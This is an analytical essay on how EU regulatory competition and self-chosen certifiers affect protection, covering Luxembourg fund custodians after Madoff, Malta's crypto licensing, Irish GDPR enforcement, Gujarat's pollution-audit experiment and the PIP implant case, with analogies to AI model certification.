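Khorana and colleagues' most robust result is that fees are lower where investor protection is stronger, the reverse of what a simple trade-off between safety and cost would predict. The evidence on custodians conflicts. Khorana and colleagues found lower fees in countries that require the custodian to be independent of the fund company, while Lang found expenses about 19 to 41 basis points higher there. Because such a rule varies only from country to country, a handful of countries can determine the result, and neither study reliably estimates how much a safer custodian costs.

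Costs have fallen slowly since then. ESMA puts the ongoing costs of equity funds, excluding exchange-traded funds, at 1.32% in 2024, down from 1.44% in 2020. Much of that fall came from cheap new funds. Among share classes on sale throughout the period, costs fell by only 2.6% of their starting level.

The passport has not given EU funds the economies of scale that US funds have, either. In 2024 the average US fund held €3,502m and the average EU fund €419m, a ratio of more than eight to one. In Lang's figures for 2011 the ratio was about seven to one. Funds Europe, reporting on an earlier edition of the ESMA study, counts more than 50,000 EU funds. ESMA finds that domestic funds are slightly cheaper on average than cross-border ones, because a cross-border promoter has to translate documents and find local distributors, though it calls this a weak driver of costs.

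The country where a fund is domiciled can do little about distribution, the fund's largest cost. Distribution accounts for 48% of the total cost of a UCITS, according to ESMA, mainly because banks and investment firms dominate sales in many member states. When a fund company pays a distributor to recommend its fund, those payments can make up to 45% of the ongoing costs. If Luxembourg halved the cost of custody and accounting, a saver in Milan might hardly notice, because the bank that sells the fund is in Milan.

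What investors pay also depends on bargaining power, since institutions can negotiate fees or take their money elsewhere. According to ESMA's figures, a retail investor who put €10,000 into a typical mix of funds for the ten years to 2024 paid about €1,700 in ongoing costs, almost twice what an institution would have paid for the same strategy. So competition between domiciles has probably lowered the cost of producing funds, but savers have received only part of the gain.

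### The Madoff losses

On 11 December 2008, American agents arrested Bernard Madoff, a New York broker who had been paying departing clients with newer clients' money and reporting trades he had never made. Several European funds had given him their assets, including LuxAlpha, a Luxembourg UCITS that had reported assets of about $1.4bn, and Thema International, an Irish UCITS. LuxAlpha's custodian was the Luxembourg arm of UBS, and Thema's was an Irish subsidiary of HSBC.

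Each fund formally had the separate depositary that the directive required, but the depositaries had delegated the safekeeping to Madoff's own firm. That firm therefore chose the investments, carried out the trades and claimed to hold the shares, so no independent party was in a position to notice that the shares did not exist. An AI assessor would have the same weakness if it let a developer run its own safety tests and then certified the results.

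Savers' rights against a fund's custodian depended on where the fund was domiciled, even among funds with the same European label, UCITS. The 1985 directive made the custodian, or depositary, liable for losses from its "unjustifiable failure to perform its obligations", but left the meaning of that phrase to the law of the fund's home state. French regulators held that a custodian had to return the assets it had taken into custody, even if a firm it had delegated to had lost them, and French courts upheld this view in cases that followed the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Luxembourg law treated the duty more as one of supervision, so a custodian could escape liability if it had chosen and monitored the other firm with proper care. If a saver in Lyon owned a French UCITS and a Luxembourg one, and both custodians had used the same fraudulent firm in New York, the French custodian would have had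 to return the lost assets but the Luxembourg one might not have.

In January 2009 the French finance minister, Christine Lagarde, complained to the European Commission and to Luxembourg, and asked for tighter common rules on custodians. Luxembourg replied that it had implemented the directive correctly. France had a commercial interest because it had led the European market in 1998 but then lost first place to Luxembourg. That interest does not make the complaint wrong, but it means that host states' complaints need checking, as home states' assurances do.

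In February 2009 Luxembourg's regulator, the CSSF, found serious failings in how UBS's Luxembourg arm had supervised the assets and ordered it to improve its procedures. But in March 2010 a Luxembourg court ruled that individual LuxAlpha investors could not sue the bank themselves and had to rely on the fund's liquidators. French savers were thus pursuing their losses in a foreign court under a foreign rule, because of a fund domicile they had probably never thought about. Lang notes that investors generally take no interest in where a fund is domiciled, although the first letters of its identification number show it.

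The EU closed most of the gap with a 2014 directive known as UCITS V, which member states had to apply from March 2016. If a financial instrument held in custody is lost, the depositary must return an identical one, or its value, without undue delay, even if it had delegated custody to another firm. It avoids liability only if it can prove that the loss came from an external event beyond its reasonable control, whose consequences no reasonable effort could have prevented. No contract can exclude this liability, and savers can invoke it directly or through the fund's management company. Detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in December 2015 also cover securities that never existed, as in Madoff's case.

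### A race to the bottom, or a gap in the rules?

Luxembourg's custodians owed savers less than French ones did, and Luxembourg gained business while France lost ground, which supports the pessimistic reading. Under the passport, France could not refuse a Luxembourg fund over Luxembourg's custody law. Its only remedy was to persuade the other member states to change the directive, and the new rule did not apply until more than seven years after Madoff's arrest.

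For this to be a race, competition must also have caused the weakness, and there is little evidence that it did. The directive left liability to national law, and lawyers could plausibly have reached Luxembourg's reading without any thought of attracting funds. The managers in Lang's survey praised the stability of Luxembourg's law and the skill of its workforce. But they were not asked about custodians' liability, which could fall under "fund law", the factor they ranked first.

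The later market shares are more informative. If soft liability had been an important part of the attraction, Luxembourg and Ireland should have lost market share to France once every country had the same rule. Instead, their joint share rose from 45% in 2011 to over half in 2019, three years after the rule took effect. Habit and the cost of moving existing funds could have delayed a decline, but promoters regularly choose where to domicile new funds, and 70% of the new share classes in ESMA's 2024 sample still came from the two countries.

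Both descriptions are therefore partly right. Competition probably did not create the gap, but the passport made it matter more, because each fund that chose Luxembourg for its expertise also brought its foreign savers under Luxembourg's custody law. Luxembourg also had little reason to tighten that law alone, since stricter liability would have raised its custodians' costs and mostly benefited savers abroad. The EU could close the gap because its legislature can bind the home state. States that recognise each other's approvals only by treaty would have had to renegotiate the treaty or withdraw from it.

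Under UCITS V, national supervisors still decide how closely to inspect a custodian, which is one reason the EU runs peer reviews of their work. The directive protects savers against lost assets but not against high fees or poor investments.

### Competition on tax under the same protection

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) show that domiciles with identical custody rules can still compete on tax. An ETF is a fund whose units trade on a stock exchange all day, and most track an index. The average ongoing cost of equity ETFs was only 0.22% a year over 2020–2024, according to ESMA, so a small difference in tax can decide where a promoter sets one up.

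The United States normally withholds 30% of the dividends that American companies pay to foreign investors. Its tax treaty with Ireland reduces the rate to 15% for Irish funds that qualify, while Luxembourg funds usually pay the full 30%. If a fund's American shares pay dividends of 1.3% a year, a Luxembourg fund loses 0.39% of its assets to this tax each year and an Irish fund loses about 0.20%. The difference is nearly as large as the average ETF's ongoing cost, and on a fund of €1bn it comes to about €2m a year.

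Promoters have responded. Ireland hosts most of Europe's ETF assets, and Amundi, Europe's largest asset manager, has merged some of its Luxembourg ETFs into Irish ones. The lower tax raises savers' returns, and they keep the same rights against the depositary. But this is a race to the top for savers only in a limited sense, because they gain from the US Treasury collecting less tax, not from the fund becoming more efficient. ETFs that track American indices through contracts with banks, instead of owning the shares, can generally avoid the tax in either country, so their promoters have less reason to leave Luxembourg.

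Tax therefore mattered more in this case than its seventh place in Lang's survey suggests. The managers he surveyed were comparing countries for UCITS in general, most of which charged more than 1% a year and did not invest only in America. The ranking of motives depends on the product and on how similar the domiciles have become in other respects.

Luxembourg could not change Ireland's treaty, so it changed its own tax and disclosure rules. In December 2024 its regulator, the CSSF, allowed actively managed ETFs to publish their holdings less often. From January 2025 Luxembourg also exempted these ETFs from its subscription tax, as it already did for index-tracking ones. Ireland's central bank relaxed its own disclosure rule in 2025. Managers dislike frequent disclosure because rivals can copy their trades, but it helps traders keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings. The UCITS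 rules do not specify how often an ETF must publish its holdings, so each regulator sets its own standard, as each state did for custodians' liability before 2016.

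## What happens when a small state's regulator licenses firms for a much larger market?

Luxembourg's funds, like many crypto exchanges and online brokers, reach customers across Europe through a passport, which lets a firm authorised in one EU member state do business in the others. The EU has common rules for each of these businesses, so a small member state can mainly vary how strictly its regulator applies them. Most of the customers a bad decision would harm live in other countries.

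### Malta's crypto licences

Since the end of 2024, companies offering crypto services in the EU have needed a licence under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), although those already in business had up to 18 months to obtain one. Malta granted its first two licences on 27 January 2025. By July it had licensed five of the EU's 39 authorised providers, behind Germany with 12 and the Netherlands with 11, according to the trade publication CoinGeek. Malta has about 0.1% of the EU's population but had issued 13% of the licences, though this count does not measure how many customers each firm had.

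In April 2025 ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, began a fast-track peer review of the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA). Staff from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and national regulators examined how the MFSA had authorised and supervised one unnamed crypto firm. In July they reported that the MFSA fully met expectations for its staff and resources, largely met them for its supervision after the licence, and only partially met them for the authorisation itself (Low, 2025, *ESMA Peer Review Finds Malta's MFSA Rushed Crypto Firm Authorisation Under MiCA*).

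The reviewers concluded that "several material issues remained unresolved at the time of the authorisation". The MFSA had not adequately assessed the firm's growth plans, conflicts of interest, governance, or the risks in its computer systems and its custody of clients' assets. Some enforcement cases against the firm were still open. A regulator has most influence over a firm before licensing it, because the firm still needs its consent. The reviewers could not tell why the MFSA had not used that influence to get the main faults corrected first, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*.

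Judging by the grades, the MFSA had enough skilled staff but still approved the firm too early. Hiring more would probably not have prevented the mistake, although an unnamed senior official had questioned in June how so small a country could check so many applications so quickly.

In its reply, the MFSA (2025) stressed that it largely met expectations overall. It attributed its speed to experience, since Malta had regulated crypto firms since 2018 under a national law similar to MiCA. Its chief executive trusted that the review would give "further confidence to those considering licensing in Malta", which is an odd conclusion to draw from a review that criticised its licensing. The MFSA also reported more than 200 inspections, 134 enforcement actions and €926,485 in penalties for 2024, apparently across all the firms it supervises. The penalties averaged about €6,900 per action, but the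 MFSA says it relies more on making firms correct their faults than on fining them.

Christopher Buttigieg, the MFSA's head of supervision, gave BusinessNow.mt better evidence that the regulator was strict. Malta had more than 180 registered crypto companies before it began licensing under the 2018 law, and only 13 obtained a licence. The MFSA's staff grew from 230 in 2018 to 550. Buttigieg set a deadline of end-September 2025 to carry out ESMA's recommendations, and said they would make Malta stronger at both supervising and attracting companies.

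The review of one firm's file shows that a common rulebook and a well-staffed regulator were not enough to ensure a thorough check. It cannot establish how often Malta approves firms too early, or whether Germany or the Netherlands does better. Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* explains that ESMA addressed much of its advice to every national regulator.

In Reuters' *Exclusive-France threatens to block crypto licence 'passporting' in EU regulatory fight* (2025), the president of France's regulator, the AMF, said crypto platforms were looking across Europe for a "weak link" that would license them with fewer requirements. She did not rule out refusing the passport, a step she called an "atomic weapon". MiCA lets a host regulator take precautionary measures against a firm licensed elsewhere, but only after notifying the home regulator and ESMA and giving the home regulator a chance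 to act.

On the same day, the French, Italian and Austrian regulators jointly called for ESMA to supervise major crypto firms. They said national practices differed widely but gave no examples. France has pushed for a stronger ESMA for years, and ESMA is based in Paris, so France's complaint should be treated with the same caution as Malta's assurances. In May 2026 the AMF's president repeated the threat but said using it would be a "serious collective failure", according to PYMNTS's *France Warns Crypto Firms of Blacklisting Risk Under EU Licensing Rules* (2026).

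### Cyprus and cross-border trading firms

The Maltese review identified risks rather than losses, but the losses from Cyprus's main export to retail investors are well documented. Many Cypriot brokers sell contracts for difference (CFDs), bets on the price of a currency, share or other asset, usually made with borrowed money. At leverage of 50 to 1, a customer who deposits €1,000 controls a position of €50,000, and a 2% move against the customer wipes out the deposit. In 2018 ESMA reported that 74–89% of retail accounts typically lost money on CFDs, with average losses per client of €1,600 to €29,000.

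Cyprus has fewer than a million people, so most of the brokers' customers live abroad. ESMA and national regulators counted about 380 firms serving retail investors across European borders in 2022, with some 7.6 million clients. Cyprus hosted 23% of the firms, Luxembourg 17% and Germany 15%. Low corporate tax and a cluster of specialist lawyers and accountants also attract brokers to Cyprus, so its share alone does not prove that brokers went there for lenient supervision.

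In 2015 ESMA set up a joint group with the Cypriot regulator, CySEC, and several host regulators to deal with aggressive selling by Cypriot firms. Three years later ESMA decided that guidance and public warnings had not protected investors enough, and it used an emergency power over products to ban the sale of binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets, to retail customers. It also capped CFD leverage at between 30 to 1 and 2 to 1, depending on the asset, and barred brokers from letting retail clients lose more than the money in their accounts.

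These limits applied to every broker selling in the EU, so a firm could not avoid them by moving from Cyprus to another member state. They were temporary, but national regulators replaced them with permanent rules. Some brokers responded by offering to move clients' accounts to sister companies outside the EU, where the limits did not apply.

Limiting the product did not fix how the firms were supervised. In March 2022 ESMA published a peer review of six regulators, including those of Cyprus, Malta, Luxembourg and Germany. It found that home regulators needed to significantly improve how they authorised and supervised firms with cross-border business, and it made specific recommendations to CySEC. Germany's inclusion suggests that large states can also neglect customers abroad. A regulator mainly hears complaints from its own residents, and its country's politicians rarely ask about losses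 elsewhere.

### Brexit and letterbox entities

Brexit gave many regulators a reason to be lenient at the same time, because financial firms in London were about to lose their passports and needed licences in the remaining member states. By April 2021 the think-tank New Financial had counted more than 440 firms that had moved something in response. Dublin attracted 135 of them, Paris 102, Luxembourg 95, Frankfurt 63 and Amsterdam 48.

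A firm could try to keep its business in London and set up a letterbox entity in the EU, meaning a company that holds the licence but has few staff and makes few decisions. The regulator that granted the licence would then have nobody important to question and few records to inspect. ESMA tried to prevent this by issuing nine principles in May 2017, before most of the applications arrived. It told national regulators to check that each firm had objective reasons for its choice of country, to refuse letterbox entities and to limit outsourcing to companies outside the EU.

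ESMA followed with detailed guidance in July. Relocating fund managers would face extra scrutiny if they had fewer than three full-time staff in the host country working on investment, risk or the oversight of contractors. ESMA also created a forum where national regulators discussed applications before deciding them, so a regulator that planned to approve a firm with few local staff had to explain why to the others.

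ESMA's review of the relocations, published in December 2022, found that national regulators differed in how much outsourcing they accepted and let some firms open with limited staff of their own. As in Malta, they sometimes granted the licence and left the firm to make improvements later.

Banks faced a more persistent supervisor in the European Central Bank (ECB), which has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. After Brexit, it examined 264 of their trading desks. In 2022 it reported that about 70% of the desks still used matching internal trades to pass their risk to another part of the group, usually outside the EU. It marked 56 desks as important enough for further action. The banks all had licences by then, but the ECB could keep pressing them to move traders and risk managers, and they could not avoid its supervision by relocating from Frankfurt to Dublin.

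Since April 2026, EU law has required fund managers to have at least two senior people who live in the EU and work for them full time. That gives a regulator someone to hold responsible, though two people may have little control over a fund that a large team in London runs.

### Ireland and the technology companies

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a company that operates in several member states has one lead regulator, in the country of its main European establishment. For Meta, Google, TikTok, LinkedIn and others, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). OpenAI joined them in February 2024, when its Irish subsidiary took responsibility for European users' data. Ireland has a strong reason to keep such companies content, because ten companies, most of them American multinationals, have in recent years paid more than half of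 its corporation tax.

Other countries have more say under the GDPR than under MiCA. The lead regulator must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the regulators cannot settle an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if that fails. The lead regulator must follow the Board's ruling.

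By the end of 2023 the board had ruled on nine such disputes, eight of which concerned Irish drafts. In four sets of cases the fines differed greatly.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | At most €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear information for users (2021) | €30m–€50m | €225m |
| Facebook and Instagram, personalised advertising (January 2023) | At most €59m in total | €390m |
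| Meta, transfers of data to the United States (May 2023) | None | €1.2bn |

The DPC's main fines on technology companies from December 2020 to May 2025 total about €4bn. At least €1.7bn of that, or roughly two-fifths, came from the board's rulings after other countries insisted, even if Ireland would otherwise have imposed the top of each range it proposed. In the advertising cases, the board also rejected Ireland's view that the law let Meta rely on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising.

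Critics also complain that the DPC is slow. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of 164 major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The DPC replied that by the end of that year it had concluded 65% of the cross-border complaints it was leading. The two figures measure different things, since the DPC's includes complaints settled by agreement between the company and the user. Such a settlement may help the user without deciding whether the company's practice is lawful.

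Ireland has a serious defence. It had imposed €3.5bn of the €5.9bn in data protection fines issued across Europe by January 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Its disputes with other regulators were also less one-sided than they can look. Only four of the 47 authorities concerned had asked for a fine over Meta's data transfers, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) argued that an order to stop the transfers was enough. The DPC's decisions have to survive appeals by companies with large legal budgets, and by early 2026 it had collected only about €20m because most fines were still before the courts.

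The DPC has also used means other than fines. In August 2024 it went to Ireland's High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its AI model, Grok. X stopped and later made its commitment to stop permanent. The DPC's budget grew from about €2m in 2014 to €28m in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep it weak.

The fines total is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ireland hosts most of the companies that could receive such large fines. The DPC's drafts are better evidence because they show what it would have done without the board, which in the largest cases was much less. But a cautious regulator that feared losing in court might have written the same drafts, so they do not prove that Ireland was protecting its tax base.

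To reduce delays, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which applies from April 2027. It generally gives a lead regulator 15 months to draft a decision in a cross-border case, with up to 12 more for complex ones. The lead regulator must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so they can dispute the scope of an investigation before it ends. The campaign group noyb, which brought several of the complaints against Meta, thinks the new procedure is too complicated and may slow cases down.

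### Bermuda's bid for equivalence

Bermuda shows how access to a large market can push a small jurisdiction towards stricter supervision. It has about 64,000 people and hosts some of the world's largest reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Under Solvency II, the EU insurance rules due to apply from January 2016, these companies risked facing extra requirements in Europe unless the European Commission found Bermuda's regime equivalent to the EU's. In 2011 the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, had judged it only partly equivalent.

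The Bermuda Monetary Authority rebuilt its rules for commercial insurers, requiring them to use broadly market-based values for assets and liabilities, publish more about their finances and run their business from a head office in Bermuda. They also had to meet a capital test similar to the one in Solvency II, the EU's insurance rules. Solvency II requires enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, while Bermuda's test requires enough to cover the average loss in the worst 1% of years. If losses followed a bell curve, Bermuda's test would be slightly stricter, at 2.67 standard deviations compared with 2.58 for the EU's.

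The European Commission granted Bermuda full equivalence for reinsurance and for the supervision of insurance groups from 1 January 2016. It left out captives and special purpose insurers, which Bermuda had kept under lighter rules. Captives are insurers that businesses set up to cover their own risks, and Bermuda had more than 700 of them. Special purpose insurers mostly take on a single, fully funded risk, such as hurricane damage, and raise the money from professional investors.

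Bermuda's exemption for captive insurers suggests that it tightened its rules to gain European recognition. If its government had simply come to believe in stricter regulation, it would have had less reason to apply it only to the companies that needed that recognition. Captive owners did not need it, and they could easily have moved to Vermont or the Cayman Islands. The exemption is also easier to defend than most, because the loss from a failed captive falls mainly on the business that owns it, whereas a failed reinsurer can leave insurers in other countries unable to pay their customers.

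Because the European Commission can withdraw equivalence, Bermuda's regulator had a continuing reason to keep its standards in line with the EU's. In 2024 the regulator tightened its rules for life insurers, after foreign regulators worried about how much pension and annuity business was moving to the island. Pressure from the United States probably mattered too, because American insurers send Bermuda much of that business.

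### Peer reviews, host powers and local staff

Peer review is the easiest remedy to use, but it has the least effect on the case that prompts it. ESMA's reviewers could grade Malta's regulator, the MFSA, but could not withdraw the licence, and the firm kept its right to operate across the EU during the review. Their advice may still improve later decisions, and publishing the review gives other regulators evidence to use against a careless one.

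Host regulators have got quicker results by acting against a particular practice than by challenging another regulator's whole judgment. In 2020, while EU rules still applied in Britain, its Financial Conduct Authority ordered four Cypriot brokers to stop selling contracts for difference to British customers after finding that they used fake celebrity endorsements to attract them. In 2023 Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, temporarily banned Meta from showing personalised advertising to users there without their consent, and fined it about €90,000 a day for failing to comply. That October the European Data Protection Board told Ireland's regulator to extend the ban across the European Economic Area.

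Both regulators could observe the harm in their own country. A host would find it harder to prove that a foreign regulator had tested an AI model badly, because the developer and the home regulator would hold the test records.

Requirements for local staff and offices make a firm easier to question and punish, but this helps only if the regulator wants to do so. They may even make the regulator more reluctant, because the government would not want to lose the extra jobs in Dublin or Nicosia.

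### Moving supervision to ESMA

Central supervision prevents firms from choosing their regulator. The EU already supervises general-purpose AI models this way. In December 2025, as part of a capital markets package, the European Commission proposed making ESMA the single supervisor of all crypto service providers. The ECB supported transferring supervision of all providers to ESMA, according to CoinGeek.

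In June 2026 Markus Ferber, who leads the European Parliament's work on this part of the package, suggested narrowing the proposal so that ESMA would supervise only "significant" crypto firms. According to PwC Legal's *Examining the June 2026 Rapporteur reports on MISP* (2026), Ferber reasoned that central supervision of small firms operating in one country would add cost without improving oversight. ESMA would still enforce the rules against market abuse for the whole sector. The Czech and Italian chambers of deputies objected that the package takes too much power from member states, although Italy's market regulator had asked for ESMA to supervise major crypto firms.

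Finance ministers agreed the key elements of their position on 9 October 2026. Only the most significant cross-border crypto firms would move to ESMA supervision immediately, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). Luxembourg, which licensed the American exchange Coinbase, accepted the compromise, as Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026) reports. Parliament's economic committee was due to vote in December, according to Roux's *Market integration proposal committee vote in European Parliament due in December* (2026). Parliament and the ministers can begin negotiations only once Parliament adopts its own position, so national regulators still issue the licences and supervise the firms.

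The narrower version may miss the problem the reviewers found in Malta, which arose when the MFSA granted the licence. If ESMA takes over only after a firm has grown, a national regulator will still decide whether to license it. The timing of the handover depends on how "significant" is defined. The Council of the EU's *Cyprus Presidency's Progress Report on the Market Integration and Supervision Package (MISP)* (2026) shows that governments favoured counting a firm's active users and were considering whether to include its customers worldwide. Including them could bring a large foreign exchange under ESMA much sooner, while counting only European users might leave it with Malta or Luxembourg for years. Governments also disagreed about how many consecutive years a firm must meet the test before it changes supervisor.

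ESMA would also depend on fees, since the Commission's plan would raise the share of its budget from the firms it supervises from about 35% to 65%. But a crypto firm could not take its fees to another EU regulator, so ESMA would have less reason to please it than a small state has. ESMA would still face competition from outside the EU, and Ferber's draft would require it to consider the "international attractiveness" of Europe's capital markets when it uses its powers.

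## What happens when firms choose their own certifier?

Financial regulators such as Malta's are public authorities, even when they compete for firms. Much product law relies instead on private certifiers, such as the EU's notified bodies. Companies normally choose and pay the certifier that assesses them. The EU AI Act gives notified bodies this role for some high-risk AI systems.

A certifier that fails Pellworth, the hypothetical AI developer, loses next year's fee and perhaps the fees of other developers who hear about it. It loses money for passing a dangerous model only if someone traces the harm back to its work. Reputation is a weak restraint if the law gives every certificate the same effect, because a strict certifier's approval then gives a developer access to no more markets than a lax one's.

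This market can fail even if nearly every certifier is careful. Suppose 50 certifiers each have a 2% chance of passing a dangerous model, and its developer can keep applying until one approves it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. EU law on medical devices now tries to prevent this. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies (the EU's designated certifiers) at once, and it must disclose earlier refusals.

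### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on the incentive problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in its water and smoke. An auditor could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

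Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of about $900.
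- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, typically ten days after the audit and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks earned up to $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust. 73% of their readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. When the colleges repeated the measurements, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

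The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firms reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary) lower than in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the original study found a clear fall only in water pollution. The result also partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

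The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Honest audits changed behaviour only where plants expected a penalty, and the regulator rarely penalised small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

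Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and software picks the auditor. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment, though another clause lets auditors take work "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that payment can create.

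The experiment tested its changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A higher fee alone, for example, would let auditors pocket the money and keep lying. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the bonus mattered. The study also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

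The Gujarat result is harder to apply to AI. A second team in Gujarat could sample the same chimney with the same instruments and compare the reading with a numerical limit, but two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether a model helps people build weapons. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might copy each other's methods instead of looking for new dangers.

Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms during the experiment, and each visit took about a day. Advanced AI has far fewer developers, and an assessor may need months to learn one developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for work of this kind, such as financial audits. One regulator had authority over all the plants and auditors in Gujarat, but no authority can assign an Estonian assessor to a Californian developer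 on behalf of fifty importing countries.

### The PIP breast implants

In the EU, a manufacturer of a riskier medical device, such as a hip implant, must hire a notified body to assess it. The manufacturer can choose a body in any member state. Approval lets the manufacturer put a CE mark on the device and sell it in every member state, subject to national registration and language rules, as *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective* explains. One careless body can therefore endanger patients throughout the EU.

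Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its breast implants. It then filled implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. EU Monitor puts the number at about 40,000 in Britain, 30,000 in France and 18,500 in Spain, and reports large exports to Brazil and Venezuela. The EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, but that did not stop the fraud.

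TÜV Rheinland said that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, and that nobody could have detected the fraud. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence disagreed in February 2021. The court held that the certifier should have noticed the "obvious discrepancy" between the approved gel PIP bought and the implants it made. As a hypothetical example, 100,000 implants of 300 grams each would need 30 tonnes of gel. If the factory's invoices showed only 10 tonnes of approved gel, the other 20 tonnes must have come from somewhere else.

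French courts had already changed direction several times. In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate about 1,700 women. An appeal court cleared the company two years later, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). France's highest court ruled against TÜV Rheinland in October 2018. By then a Toulon court had ordered it to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in a second case covering 20,000 women in 14 countries, as Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants* reports.

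The 2021 ruling in Aix covered more than 13,000 women, but three months later the Paris Court of Appeal dismissed many other claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). France's highest court was still ruling on appeals in May 2023, thirteen years after the implants left the market.

German courts rejected the claims in more than 240 decisions, as did courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain, according to TÜV Rheinland's own account, *PIP breast implants* (2023). In 2017, the European Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but must act on evidence that a device may break the rules. It left liability to national courts, which apply different tests of fault, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) points out. The same failure could therefore cost the firm millions in one country and nothing in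 another, as with the custodians of Madoff's European funds.

### A sham hip implant

PIP deceived its certifier. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how certifiers would respond to a bad product whose faults were disclosed. They invented a metal hip implant modelled on a recalled one, and wrote in its file that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. Posing as a Chinese manufacturer, they approached 14 notified bodies in five countries.

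Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* says that bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the fake hip design, and that the Czech body's fee depended on whether the implant passed. *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) reports that quotes ranged from €2,750 to €50,000 and that few of the bodies said they would insist on a clinical study. An official at the Czech body, ITC, said it was on the side of manufacturers, "not on the side of patients". A Hungarian body said its clients rarely, if ever, failed.

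In *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, Cohen (2012) describes a pitch in Seoul by a company that called itself the exclusive partner of the Czech body ITC and claimed more than 1,000 clients. European patients could therefore depend on work done in South Korea under ITC's authority.

The investigation has limits, because the journalists recorded only sales meetings and early reviews, and no body completed a full assessment of the implant. ITC said it had followed the law. SGS, a large inspection company that the journalists also approached, said its technical review would have caught the problem, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. Even if that is true, a manufacturer needs only one certificate, so the most lenient bodies matter more than the average one.

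Liability could give certifiers a strong incentive because damages can be far larger than their fees. The second Toulon case alone exposed TÜV Rheinland to €60m, 1,200 times the highest fee quoted for the hip. A certifier charging that fee would lose all of its fee income if it had to pay that much on one in every 1,200 certificates. But the PIP litigation gives certifiers little reason to expect that courts will consistently make them pay.

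### Fewer certifiers and longer queues

The EU responded by checking the certifiers more closely. In January 2013 it began voluntary joint assessments, in which officials from several member states and the European Commission inspected a notified body together. Maxwell (2013) reports in *Notified bodies dropping like flies* that they had inspected twelve bodies by October, and that authorities had sanctioned at least five. New rules adopted that September let a member state designate a notified body only after a joint assessment. Bodies that made no surprise factory visits also risked losing their designation under the rules, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

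When a small member state designates a body on its own, most of the patients affected by that body's work live in other countries. A passport has the same weakness. Joint assessments address it by involving officials from those countries, who have more reason to examine the body's work closely.

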